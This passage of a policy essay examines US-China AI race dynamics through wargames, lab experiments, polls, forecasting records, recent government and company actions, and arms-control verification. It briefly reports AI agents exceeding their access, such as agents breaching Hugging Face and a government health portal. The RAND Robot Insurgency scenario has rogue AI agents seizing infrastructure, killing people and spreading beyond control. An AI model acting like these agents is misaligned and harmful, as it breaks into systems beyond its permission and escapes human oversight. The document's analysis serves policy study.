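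Two Moonshots belongs to a series of two-hour exercises for 10 to 16 people. Girven, who works on the series at RAND, describes the players as policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. He counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play. That averages 13 or 14 players per run, so Two Moonshots probably had about 80 players overall.

The players often wanted to help American developers by investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and they discussed giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. But first they had to decide what to believe, because China's 12-month timetable might be unrealistic and the American company had an obvious interest in claiming success. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly and to judge whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

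Players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American development or hindering China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

This pattern fits the models of racing and pausing, which predict that a bigger prize favours racing and a worse catastrophe favours restraint. The exercise also revealed a danger that the models leave out. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage thought the government would have to bypass its usual procedures to act in time. A government that overestimated its rival, as the United States did during the missile gap, might therefore skip the reviews that could catch the mistake.

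### An attack from an unknown source

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a second report from the series, describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. A cyberattack takes over autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. The players, acting as the president's senior security advisers, don't know who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

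In the first turn, the players' responses depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| An AI agent that nobody controls | Work with China at once to lock down networks and stop it spreading |

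The players recognised that they couldn't mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. They looked for measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might have been compromised. They favoured more aggressive action because they feared another attack, even though they still didn't know who had carried out the first.

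One proposal is to deter a bid for superintelligence through covert sabotage. A government whose AI systems suddenly failed might suspect a foreign attack, an accident or a loss of control. If it wrongly blamed its rival for a loss of control, it would confront the country whose help it most needed.

In the second turn, players knew who the attacker was, but many still thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to AI agents that had spread so widely. They wanted to shut down vulnerable machines, but they didn't know which ones or whether the government could do it. They also wanted to know what the agents were trying to achieve, which the scenario did not reveal.

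### Games in which the rival can answer

In RAND's exercises, all the players advise the same president and the designers decide what China does, so the players can recommend a threat without finding out how a Chinese team would answer it. Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Britain first developed in 2018, gives the rivals their own teams. There are typically four, representing governments and technology companies, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

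*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024. In the games, American companies usually sided with the American government and Chinese companies with the Chinese government. Companies told governments that safety was important but often gave it a low priority internally. Teams spied on one another constantly, and the theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events.

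AI races in the wargame often ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying "radically transformative AI", the game's term for AI that would remake society. But teams often reached such AI at about the same time, so no single winner emerged. Some teams also used force earlier, mostly over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Interrupting the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it, and made relations less stable.

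Good outcomes almost always required coordination, but teams found it hard to cooperate and usually managed it only when governments took control of their companies or partnered with them. Even after agreeing to slow down, teams often deceived one another. The facilitators came to think it was critical to have an agreement that guaranteed the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, especially if such an agreement protected Western countries.

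These results are more alarming than the record of nuclear programmes, in which great powers considered attacking one another but held back. This may be because the losers in the game face a larger and faster shift in power than any government faced in the nuclear cases, or because players risk less by attacking than real governments would. The paper can't establish why the results differ, partly because its findings come from structured interviews with the three senior facilitators rather than a count of what happened in each game. It says races "often" led to military action, while Axios wrote that governments "sometimes" resorted to it.

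### What the games can establish

The published exercises differ greatly in size and subject. The number of players in Two Moonshots is the estimate above, based on the series average.

| Exercise | Runs | Players | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | About 80 | A race to AGI |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 | A cyberattack by AI agents |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 | A pandemic from an AI-designed virus |
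| European exercises | 3 | 45–60 | AI safety and cyber misuse |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Usually four teams a game | A race to transformative AI |

The figures for Viral Uplift come from RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on that scenario. A response that one group in three would choose has about a 9% chance of never appearing in six runs. Over 43 games, even a response that one group in 20 would choose has an 11% chance of never appearing. So the longer series is better for finding out which responses are possible, provided that someone records them. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations so far, and Smith and colleagues say the team plans to look for trends once it has enough runs of a single scenario.

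Running a wargame more times won't help much if the players are unlike the people who would make the real decisions. In Robot Insurgency, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and 11 of them took part in the same run. Another run had one official, two senior analysts and nine junior analysts. Junior analysts may understand AI better than cabinet members, but they have less experience giving a president advice that could start a war.

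Most of the players in these exercises were probably American. The main exception is three exercises that Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). None of those countries is the main rival in the American scenarios. Americans playing China are a poor substitute for Chinese officials. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising found that even American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other.

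Designers' assumptions also affect the results. In an exercise described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The moderator's judgment was reasonable, but it didn't come from the players' decisions. The RAND team deliberately emphasised loss of control in Robot Insurgency, and Intelligence Rising is partly intended to make players more aware of catastrophic risk. Philanthropies that fund work on those risks, including Open Philanthropy, helped pay for the RAND research, though RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

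Players in wargames also don't face real consequences. Someone who recommends a missile strike in a two-hour exercise doesn't have to live through the retaliation. This could make players more aggressive than real leaders, but it could also make them more cautious, because they don't face rivals, voters or generals who accuse them of weakness.

Girven says the goal of RAND's exercises is "not prediction but preparedness". Games can still help with prediction if they show which beliefs lead to which responses. Suppose officials who believe in a lasting first-mover advantage choose an aggressive response 80% of the time in games, while other officials do so 20% of the time. If 30% of a government's decision-makers held that belief, we would expect 38% of all its decision-makers to choose aggression. If 70% held it, we would expect 62%. The games could provide the 80% and 20% rates, but not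 the share of decision-makers in Washington or Beijing who would hold the belief when the crisis came.

Players' belief in a first-mover advantage may not have caused their responses in Two Moonshots. They brought their own views to the game, and someone who already wanted to confront China may have found such an advantage easier to believe in. A better test would randomly assign one of two briefings to otherwise identical groups, one saying that a lead in AGI would last and the other that rivals would soon catch up. If the groups then made different recommendations, the briefing would be the likely cause.

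### Races in the laboratory

Experiments with volunteers make this kind of comparison easier. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people recruited online each played a company competing with one other to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. They could see each other's previous choice, progress in the race, and accumulated money and risk.

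The researchers set a reckless player's maximum risk of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%. Before the race began, they also measured each player's general willingness to gamble, to distinguish people who like risk from people whom the race had made reckless.

The simple version of the theory, described earlier, predicts that both players will be reckless at 10%. It makes no clear prediction at 60% or 90%, where mutual recklessness and mutual caution are both stable.

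The paper's title states its main finding, that falling behind leads to unsafe development. This agrees with the models in which a trailing competitor gambles because caution would mean certain defeat. However, the researchers assigned only the level of risk, not who fell behind, which depended on how the race went. A player often falls behind because the other has skipped precautions, so one who then switches to unsafe development could be trying to catch up or to retaliate. A player who only wants to catch up might be satisfied with a share of the prize, while one who is retaliating might stop if the opponent became more careful.

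Because a setback affects only the reckless player, the experiment also doesn't test how people behave when a disaster would ruin both sides.

*Communication in Coordination Games* (1992) tested whether talking helps people who are playing a trust game for money. Without communication, nearly all pairs settled on the safer option, even though both players would have earned more if both had chosen the riskier one. When both players could first make a non-binding announcement of what they intended to do, nearly all pairs reached the better outcome. Letting only one player make an announcement helped much less.

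That suggests that even an informal exchange between two governments could prevent a race that neither wants. But nobody in this experiment gained by lying, because a player who chose the less risky option earned the same whatever the other did. In the AI trust game described earlier, a country that races gets 4 if its rival holds back and 2 if the rival races too, so a country that has decided to race gains by promising restraint. Governments would therefore have more reason to doubt each other's announcements than the players had.

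### What the public wants

Polls suggest that many people would prefer slower development than either racing government might choose. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable, while 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, so its choice of questions deserves some scrutiny.

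People who want nobody to build a superintelligence may not want their own country to stop while a rival continues. To predict public pressure on a government, a poll would have to cover both situations. Even then, the government might decide in secret, before the public had formed an opinion.

Survey experiments can show what would change people's minds about using force. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked British and American adults about attacking a hypothetical country that was developing nuclear weapons. They randomly varied how they described the country. In both Britain and the United States, support for a strike was more than ten percentage points lower when the country was described as a democracy.

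If the same attitude applies to AI, Americans would tolerate an attack on a Chinese project more readily than one on an ally's project with the same capabilities. But respondents were judging a country that did not yet have nuclear weapons, and support would probably fall if they expected nuclear retaliation. Officials may also weigh the target's identity and the risk of retaliation differently from the public.

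### The record of political forecasts

Instead of running games or polls, a government could ask experts what its rival will do. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades testing how well such experts predict events, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics. The questions included whether governments would fall and whether countries would go to war. On average, the experts did little better than treating every outcome as equally likely, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends.

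Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-informed people from other fields. How people reasoned mattered more, and those who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who combined several explanations and readily admitted doubt. This is a reason to be wary of predicting the response to a superintelligence from a single theory, such as nuclear deterrence or the prisoner's dilemma.

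Tetlock later found that some people forecast much better than this. In a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, his team identified "superforecasters" who were consistently more accurate than other participants. But most questions had a clear answer within about a year, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. Tetlock has written that accuracy in his earlier study fell towards chance for events about five years away.

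The response to a rival's superintelligence is harder to forecast than most subjects in the tournament, because it might be several years off, it has never happened before, and people may disagree afterwards about whether a given event counted. A forecaster could still do well on narrower questions with a deadline, such as whether a government will restrict chip sales within six months. Several correct answers to such questions would be some evidence of good judgement about the larger one, though a leader facing the loss of national independence might behave unlike any leader in the earlier questions.

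The spread of nuclear weapons is a closer comparison. In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 there were at most seven, counting India, which had tested a device in 1974, and Israel, which has never confirmed having nuclear weapons. There are now nine.

Many more countries could have built nuclear weapons than chose to. Some relied on an ally's protection, some decided that the drawbacks were too great, and some gave up under pressure. Predicting how many countries will be able to build a weapon, or to sabotage a data centre, is therefore easier than predicting how many will do it.

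### Forecasts that change what happens

Kennedy's figures were also a warning. He said the number of nuclear powers could grow this much "unless we are successful", and he was pressing for a ban on nuclear tests at the time. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to a partial ban that August, and five years later countries began signing the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. If fear of a world with 20 nuclear powers helped produce those agreements, the forecast helped prevent what it predicted. It may also have been too high from the start, and we can't tell from the outcome alone which explanation is right.

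A forecast can also be self-fulfilling. The sociologist Robert Merton introduced that term in 1948, using the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers hear it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. The same can happen in a trust game. With the payoffs used earlier for a catastrophe loss of 4, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to hold back too.

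Suppose two governments each put that chance at 60%. Each expects 3.6 from holding back and 3.2 from racing, so both hold back. Then a respected study persuades both that the chance is only 40%. Each now expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.8 from racing, so both race. The study appears to have been right, although neither government would have raced without it.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the same study would change nothing, because both governments would race anyway. Forecasts therefore have the most influence when the payoffs allow more than one stable outcome, which is also when they are hardest to get right.

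Deterrence can make an accurate forecast of sabotage look wrong. If the leader is convinced that a bid for dominance would bring sabotage, it may not make the bid, and no sabotage occurs. A government that concluded from this that the threat was empty and pressed ahead could provoke the attack that its earlier caution had prevented.

Wargames can influence events in the same way, because some of the players help make policy. An official who has watched the losing side attack in several games may expect a real rival to attack as well. That official could then argue for striking first, or for a hotline or inspections, which would make an attack less likely. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising say that running the games made them much more worried about a war over AI.

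## How have the United States, China and the AI companies responded so far?

Since 2024, the American government has mostly tried to win an AI race and hold China back, while still allowing some sales of advanced chips to China. China has invested heavily in AI but has not clearly tried to reach superintelligence first. By late 2026, the two governments were also discussing the risks. The table sorts the main events by four possible responses: accepting a rival's project, racing it, seeking an agreement, or coercing the rival.

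| Date | Who | What they did | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI | Promised to help a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI | Accept |
| From 2022 | US government | Restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China | Coerce |
| November 2024 | A US congressional commission | Called for a Manhattan Project for AGI | Race |
| July 2025 | US government | Published its AI Action Plan | Race |
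| November 2025 | US government | Launched the Genesis Mission | Race |
| December 2025 | US government | Allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China | Accept |
| 2025–26 | China | Promoted its own chips and the wide use of AI | Race, though not clearly to superintelligence |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Weakened its pledge to pause | Race |
| September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Promised to let outside evaluators in | Agree |
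| September 2026 | President Trump | Dismissed calls to slow down | Race |
| September 2026 | United States and China | Set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Agree |
| November 2026 | US government | Tightened the chip restrictions | Coerce |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi Jinping | Agreed to keep humans involved in military AI decisions | Agree |

Some of these events could go under more than one heading. Chip restrictions, for example, coerce China and also help American companies stay ahead.

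### Racing a rival while selling it chips

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). When Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, he compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. But his order instructed the Department of Energy to use government data and supercomputers for AI-assisted scientific research, not to build AGI.

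In its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, the Trump administration promised to remove regulations that it thought were slowing American companies down. It also supported safety research on understanding and controlling AI systems. In the models of racing, however, a government that cares mainly about speed would make much the same choices.

In September 2026, after prominent figures had called for a slowdown, Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead lets the front-runner take more precautions, but Trump did not want to use the lead he claimed that way, possibly because he sees little danger. At a summit in Shenzhen that November, he called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements" that needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders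 agree on human control of military SI*. A leader who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely is in a prisoner's dilemma, so Trump's choice to race fits the models.

Trump's chip policy fits the models less well. The United States began restricting sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In April 2025 the Trump administration also blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but it reversed this within months. In December it agreed to license sales of the much more powerful H200. Rendall and colleagues take this loosening as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

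Supporters of the chip sales to China argued that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That could make sense in a commercial competition lasting decades, but it makes little sense if the first country to build a superintelligence will dominate all the others within a few years, because the chips could help China build one. The US government therefore seems either to doubt that a superintelligence would bring such dominance or to value the sales enough to take the risk.

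In November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the policy again by restricting China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power they could not buy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against Chinese models that attackers were using to hack computer systems.

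But the timing of the new effort to close loopholes suggests another motive. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* links the effort to a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive had resigned that month over his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. If the scandal prompted the effort, a model of the balance of power could not have predicted its timing.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

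American officials often say they must hurry because China is racing, so it matters whether that is true. In Katzke and Futerman's example, officials decided whether to build a superintelligence based on how likely they thought China was to build one.

Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race. They point out that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can download, including Americans. A government that expected those models to bring it lasting dominance would probably stop developers from publishing them.

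China's official plans are ambitious but concentrate on using AI throughout the economy. A 2017 plan set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. A country could meet those targets without building a superintelligence.

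Chinese spending on AI also gives little sign of a sprint. In February 2025, Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, announced plans to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years. That is about $18 billion a year, while Amazon planned to invest about $100 billion in 2025. Alibaba later said it would spend more. The comparison is only a rough guide to intentions, because American restrictions limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy.

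Statements by Chinese companies suggest otherwise. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, has said that its goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a step towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge an October 2025 news report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. These companies do not set national policy, though the Chinese government has more power to direct them than the American government has to direct American companies.

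China's chip purchases may be more revealing. Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. A government in a hurry to build a superintelligence would probably want every good chip it could get. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a government would have a 20% chance of ordering few H200s, and a more patient one a 60% chance. If we first thought the two equally likely, the low orders would reduce our estimate of the chance that China was in a hurry from 50% to 25%.

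The low orders are consistent with a slower race, since a country that expected to compete for decades would want its own chips. Bessent also had a reason to present China as far behind and American restrictions as effective.

The best argument against Rendall and colleagues is that a rival's public behaviour may reveal little about its plans. The Soviet Union hid most of its biological weapons programme for years while publicly supporting a ban. If China had a secret superintelligence project, it might also talk mainly about economic growth and international cooperation, particularly if it was behind and wanted the United States to slow down.

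China could also join a race later even if it isn't racing now. It has capable companies, a growing chip industry and a government that could order them to work together. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, says China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Rendall and colleagues are probably right about China's current national policy, judging by the public evidence. China is competing hard to make and use AI, but nothing in its published plans or known spending suggests that its leaders have organised the country to reach superintelligence first. This evidence is weaker support for the claim that they wouldn't do so if they believed an American superintelligence was near, because in the models China's response depends on that belief, and its leaders may not have held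 it during the period the evidence covers.

### When the rival is a pretext

Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, goes further than Rendall and colleagues. In a 2026 book chapter, *The most dangerous fiction*, he concludes that the story that China is racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). Chinese companies' talk of superintelligence doesn't refute him, because they have not said they are pursuing it for geopolitical dominance.

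According to Rendall and colleagues, much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. Some people who promote the story probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat. The researchers compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign danger. One example is the US Air Force's 1960 estimates of Soviet missiles, though the Air Force may also have sincerely feared a large Soviet force.

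A group can benefit from a claim that is true, so a better test of whether a threat is a pretext is whether the group also supports policies that a real threat would justify but that would harm its own interests. Technology companies benefit from lighter regulation whether or not China is racing, so their support for it is weak evidence of what they fear. In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Actions that accelerate American innovation would help Meta even if it had no foreign competitors.

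Chip restrictions are a better test of what drives American policy, because they reduce American companies' sales. The government has kept its promise to reduce regulation, which the industry wanted anyway, but has wavered on the chip restrictions, which Nvidia lobbied against so it could keep selling to China. This pattern is easier to explain if commercial interests shape American policy at least as much as fear of a Chinese superintelligence does.

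China may also be using its rival to justify what it already wanted. Its leaders were trying to reduce the country's dependence on foreign chips well before the United States restricted sales in 2022. The restrictions made this more urgent and gave the government a stronger argument for telling companies to buy Chinese chips. But the threat in this case was clearly real, so it was also a genuine reason for the policy.

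### What companies promise to do about rivals

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, is the clearest promise by an AI company to give way to a rival. It says a typical trigger for OpenAI to stop competing might be another project having a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years. The promise covers only projects that share OpenAI's values and take safety seriously, and OpenAI decides which ones qualify. OpenAI can therefore keep racing a company it considers careless, even though a race would be most dangerous in that case.

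Anthropic pledged in 2023 to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It rewrote this policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's reasoning closely matches the Armstrong model, in which a team without a lead skips all precautions to avoid losing the race.

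The new policy is understandable for one company, but it would work badly if every company adopted it. Two evenly matched companies would each refuse to pause because neither had a significant lead, even if both preferred to pause together. A promise to pause whenever the other did would suit a trust game better, if each could check on the other. It is also hard to know how much Anthropic's decision was about its rivals, since a pause would have cost it revenue in any case. We would have stronger evidence if Anthropic gained a clear lead, because we could then see whether it used that lead to slow down.

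Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, argues that fierce competition is already making AI companies cut corners on safety and security, which is consistent with the models of racing. He warns that the consequences will grow from flawed consumer products to catastrophic security failures as AI becomes more capable.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, since it couldn't coordinate alone.

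Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, wrote that Amodei was right, but his agreement does not amount to a commitment. Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, although he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

The response fits the models fairly well. Letting evaluators in barely slows a company down, so it can go first without much risk, and a rival loses little by matching it. Slowing down puts a company much further behind if its rivals carry on. A single large company that thinks the danger is small can therefore keep the others from slowing down, just as one optimistic government is enough to start a race in Abraham and colleagues' game.

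Companies can also be divided internally. VOA reported that in November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning that humanity might lose control of superintelligence. He wanted researchers to leave what he called the "default path". Meta's chief executive has resisted a general slowdown, and the essay did not commit the company to anything.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

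American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026. Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington, and their governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to set up a channel to report serious incidents to each other.

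The American name for these talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is not evidence that the two governments are negotiating over superintelligence in the usual sense. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' versions of the agreement, and China's refers simply to AI.

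Recent accidents had given both governments a reason to want the incident channel. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an AI agent from the United States or China accidentally breached the other country's systems, that country might mistake it for a deliberate attack, as players could in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise.

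The channel will help only if the two sides agree on when to use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, calls for a shared definition of a serious loss of control and for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a side fails to report one.

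Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. After the meeting, he announced that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in control of military AI is much weaker than it sounds. It did not appear in any written statement, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to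 keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Xi had already agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement covers more kinds of military action but sets vaguer limits.

Both governments kept competing. The American chip restrictions came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. At the same summit, Trump rejected any "globalist regulation" of AI. The week before, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called for more dialogue and cooperation on AI and criticised treating technology as a security matter, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026).

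Robert Jervis argued that cooperation is easier when cheating brings little gain, which helps explain why they could agree on these subjects. A country that failed to report an accident would not get much closer to superintelligence. The military understanding could be harder to keep, because an army that let machines decide might act faster than its enemy. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, says the Chinese armed forces want AI for that purpose.

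Experts disagree about whether America's lead makes further agreement more likely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the lead makes him more willing to talk, although Chan considers an arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can achieve, because China still hopes to catch up. Both views fit the Armstrong model, but they imply different policies, since Chan's suggests the United States could safely offer more now.

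The talks may also have less to do with AI than they appear to. They grew out of trade negotiations, and both governments wanted to preserve a trade-war truce that was due to expire in January 2027. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, thinks China's aim in the year's summits was to prolong the negotiations. A government with that aim would agree to a dialogue on AI even if it expected no progress on safety.

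The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that the United States and China had confirmed their next AI dialogue for 27 November. This shows that both planned to continue after Shenzhen, but not that the session took place or produced anything. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump and Xi also expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

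In a commentary for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggested that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would be more demanding than reporting accidents because they could delay products on both sides. They still might not restrain a company that trained a superintelligence and used it only internally.

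## When can rivals agree to hold back, and keep to it?

A leader that expects a dangerous reaction has less to gain from racing. In Abraham and colleagues' game with a catastrophe cost of 1, each country got a payoff of 6 if both held back and 7 if it raced alone, so both raced. If racing alone also brought a 20% chance of an attack that lowers the racer's payoff by 10, its expected payoff would fall to 5, and mutual restraint would become stable.

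But the leader may race in secret instead. If secrecy lowers its payoff by 0.2 but cuts the chance of an attack to 5%, racing in secret is worth 6.3, which is better than holding back. The leader may also prefer to speed up if that lets it finish before its rivals can respond.

Fear of a reaction therefore favours agreement only if rivals would probably notice a secret project in time and would leave the leader alone if it held back. If there were a 10% chance that they would attack it anyway, holding back would be worth 5, no more than racing openly.

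### Enough inspection, but not too much

Governments could make cheating visible by opening their territory to inspectors, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. An agreement has to reveal enough to catch cheating without giving the inspecting side a dangerous military advantage, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

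Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to make sure Germany stayed weaker. But the great powers managed to limit large warships, which their spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could watch from outside.

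Their model also gives a condition for a deal that relies on spies and satellites. If a state cares about the future almost as much as the present, it keeps the deal when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds before the other side can respond, τ is the chance of detection if it doesn't, and k is the programme's cost. G is how much better off a successful cheat is than one that gets caught, and S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

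Suppose λ = 0.1, G = 40, k = 1 and S = 10. Inspections raise τ, but they can also lower S, because a state that has learned how to attack will want more in return for not attacking. The table uses invented numbers and adapts the formula to include this effect.

| Situation | Cheat expects to lose | Cheat expects to gain | Does the deal last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies alone, with a 10% chance of detection | 1.9 | 3 | No |
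| Inspections with a 50% chance of detection that expose little (S = 8) | 4.4 | 3 | Yes |
| The same inspections, but they expose a lot (S = 5) | 2.75 | 3 | No |
| Certain detection that exposes little, but a 30% chance of immediate success | 8 | 11 | No |

In the last row, even perfect inspectors may raise the alarm too late. Vaynman and Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, similarly think that an AI agreement is possible only if cheating would bring no more than a brief, limited lead and the first AGI would not let its owner eliminate its adversaries. So governments that expect the first AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage have the least reason to trust an agreement, however good the inspectors are.

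Fear of losing control has the opposite effect, because a successful cheat's own system might ruin it. If that fear reduced G from 40 to 20, the cheat in the last row would expect to gain only 5, and the deal would last. A deal between leaders who take the danger seriously can therefore last with weaker inspections.

### Inspecting a data centre

Counting the chips in a data centre wouldn't show what they were being used for. To find out, inspectors might need to see the developer's algorithms and training data, which a rival could copy. The inspectors would also learn how the building gets its power and cooling, which would help a saboteur.

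Vaynman and Volpe say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses are too alike and too mixed for safe inspection. Their argument builds on *Dual Use Deception* (2023), their earlier work on technologies with both civilian and military uses. They reject the popular idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. States could let inspectors into nuclear power plants because the plants revealed little about their armed forces. But an inspector who understood a country's best AI models might learn about its weapons, intelligence work and industry.

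This objection is weaker for simpler checks, since an inspector can confirm that a chip is switched off without seeing any code. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and funding research on verification. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring other countries' computing without their help, which would avoid the exposure that inspections bring.

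Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would lead to inspections, but the threat could also make inspections harder to accept. By Coe and Vaynman's logic, a data centre's owner would be especially reluctant to let in inspectors from a government that has threatened to disable it.

### Four forms of restraint

Proposals for restraint differ in how much they ask of a rival:

| Proposal | Needs the rival's consent? | Needs intrusive inspection? | Reduces the risk of losing control? |
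|---|---|---|---|
| A verified halt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement on uses | Yes | Yes, of the finished system | Not by itself |
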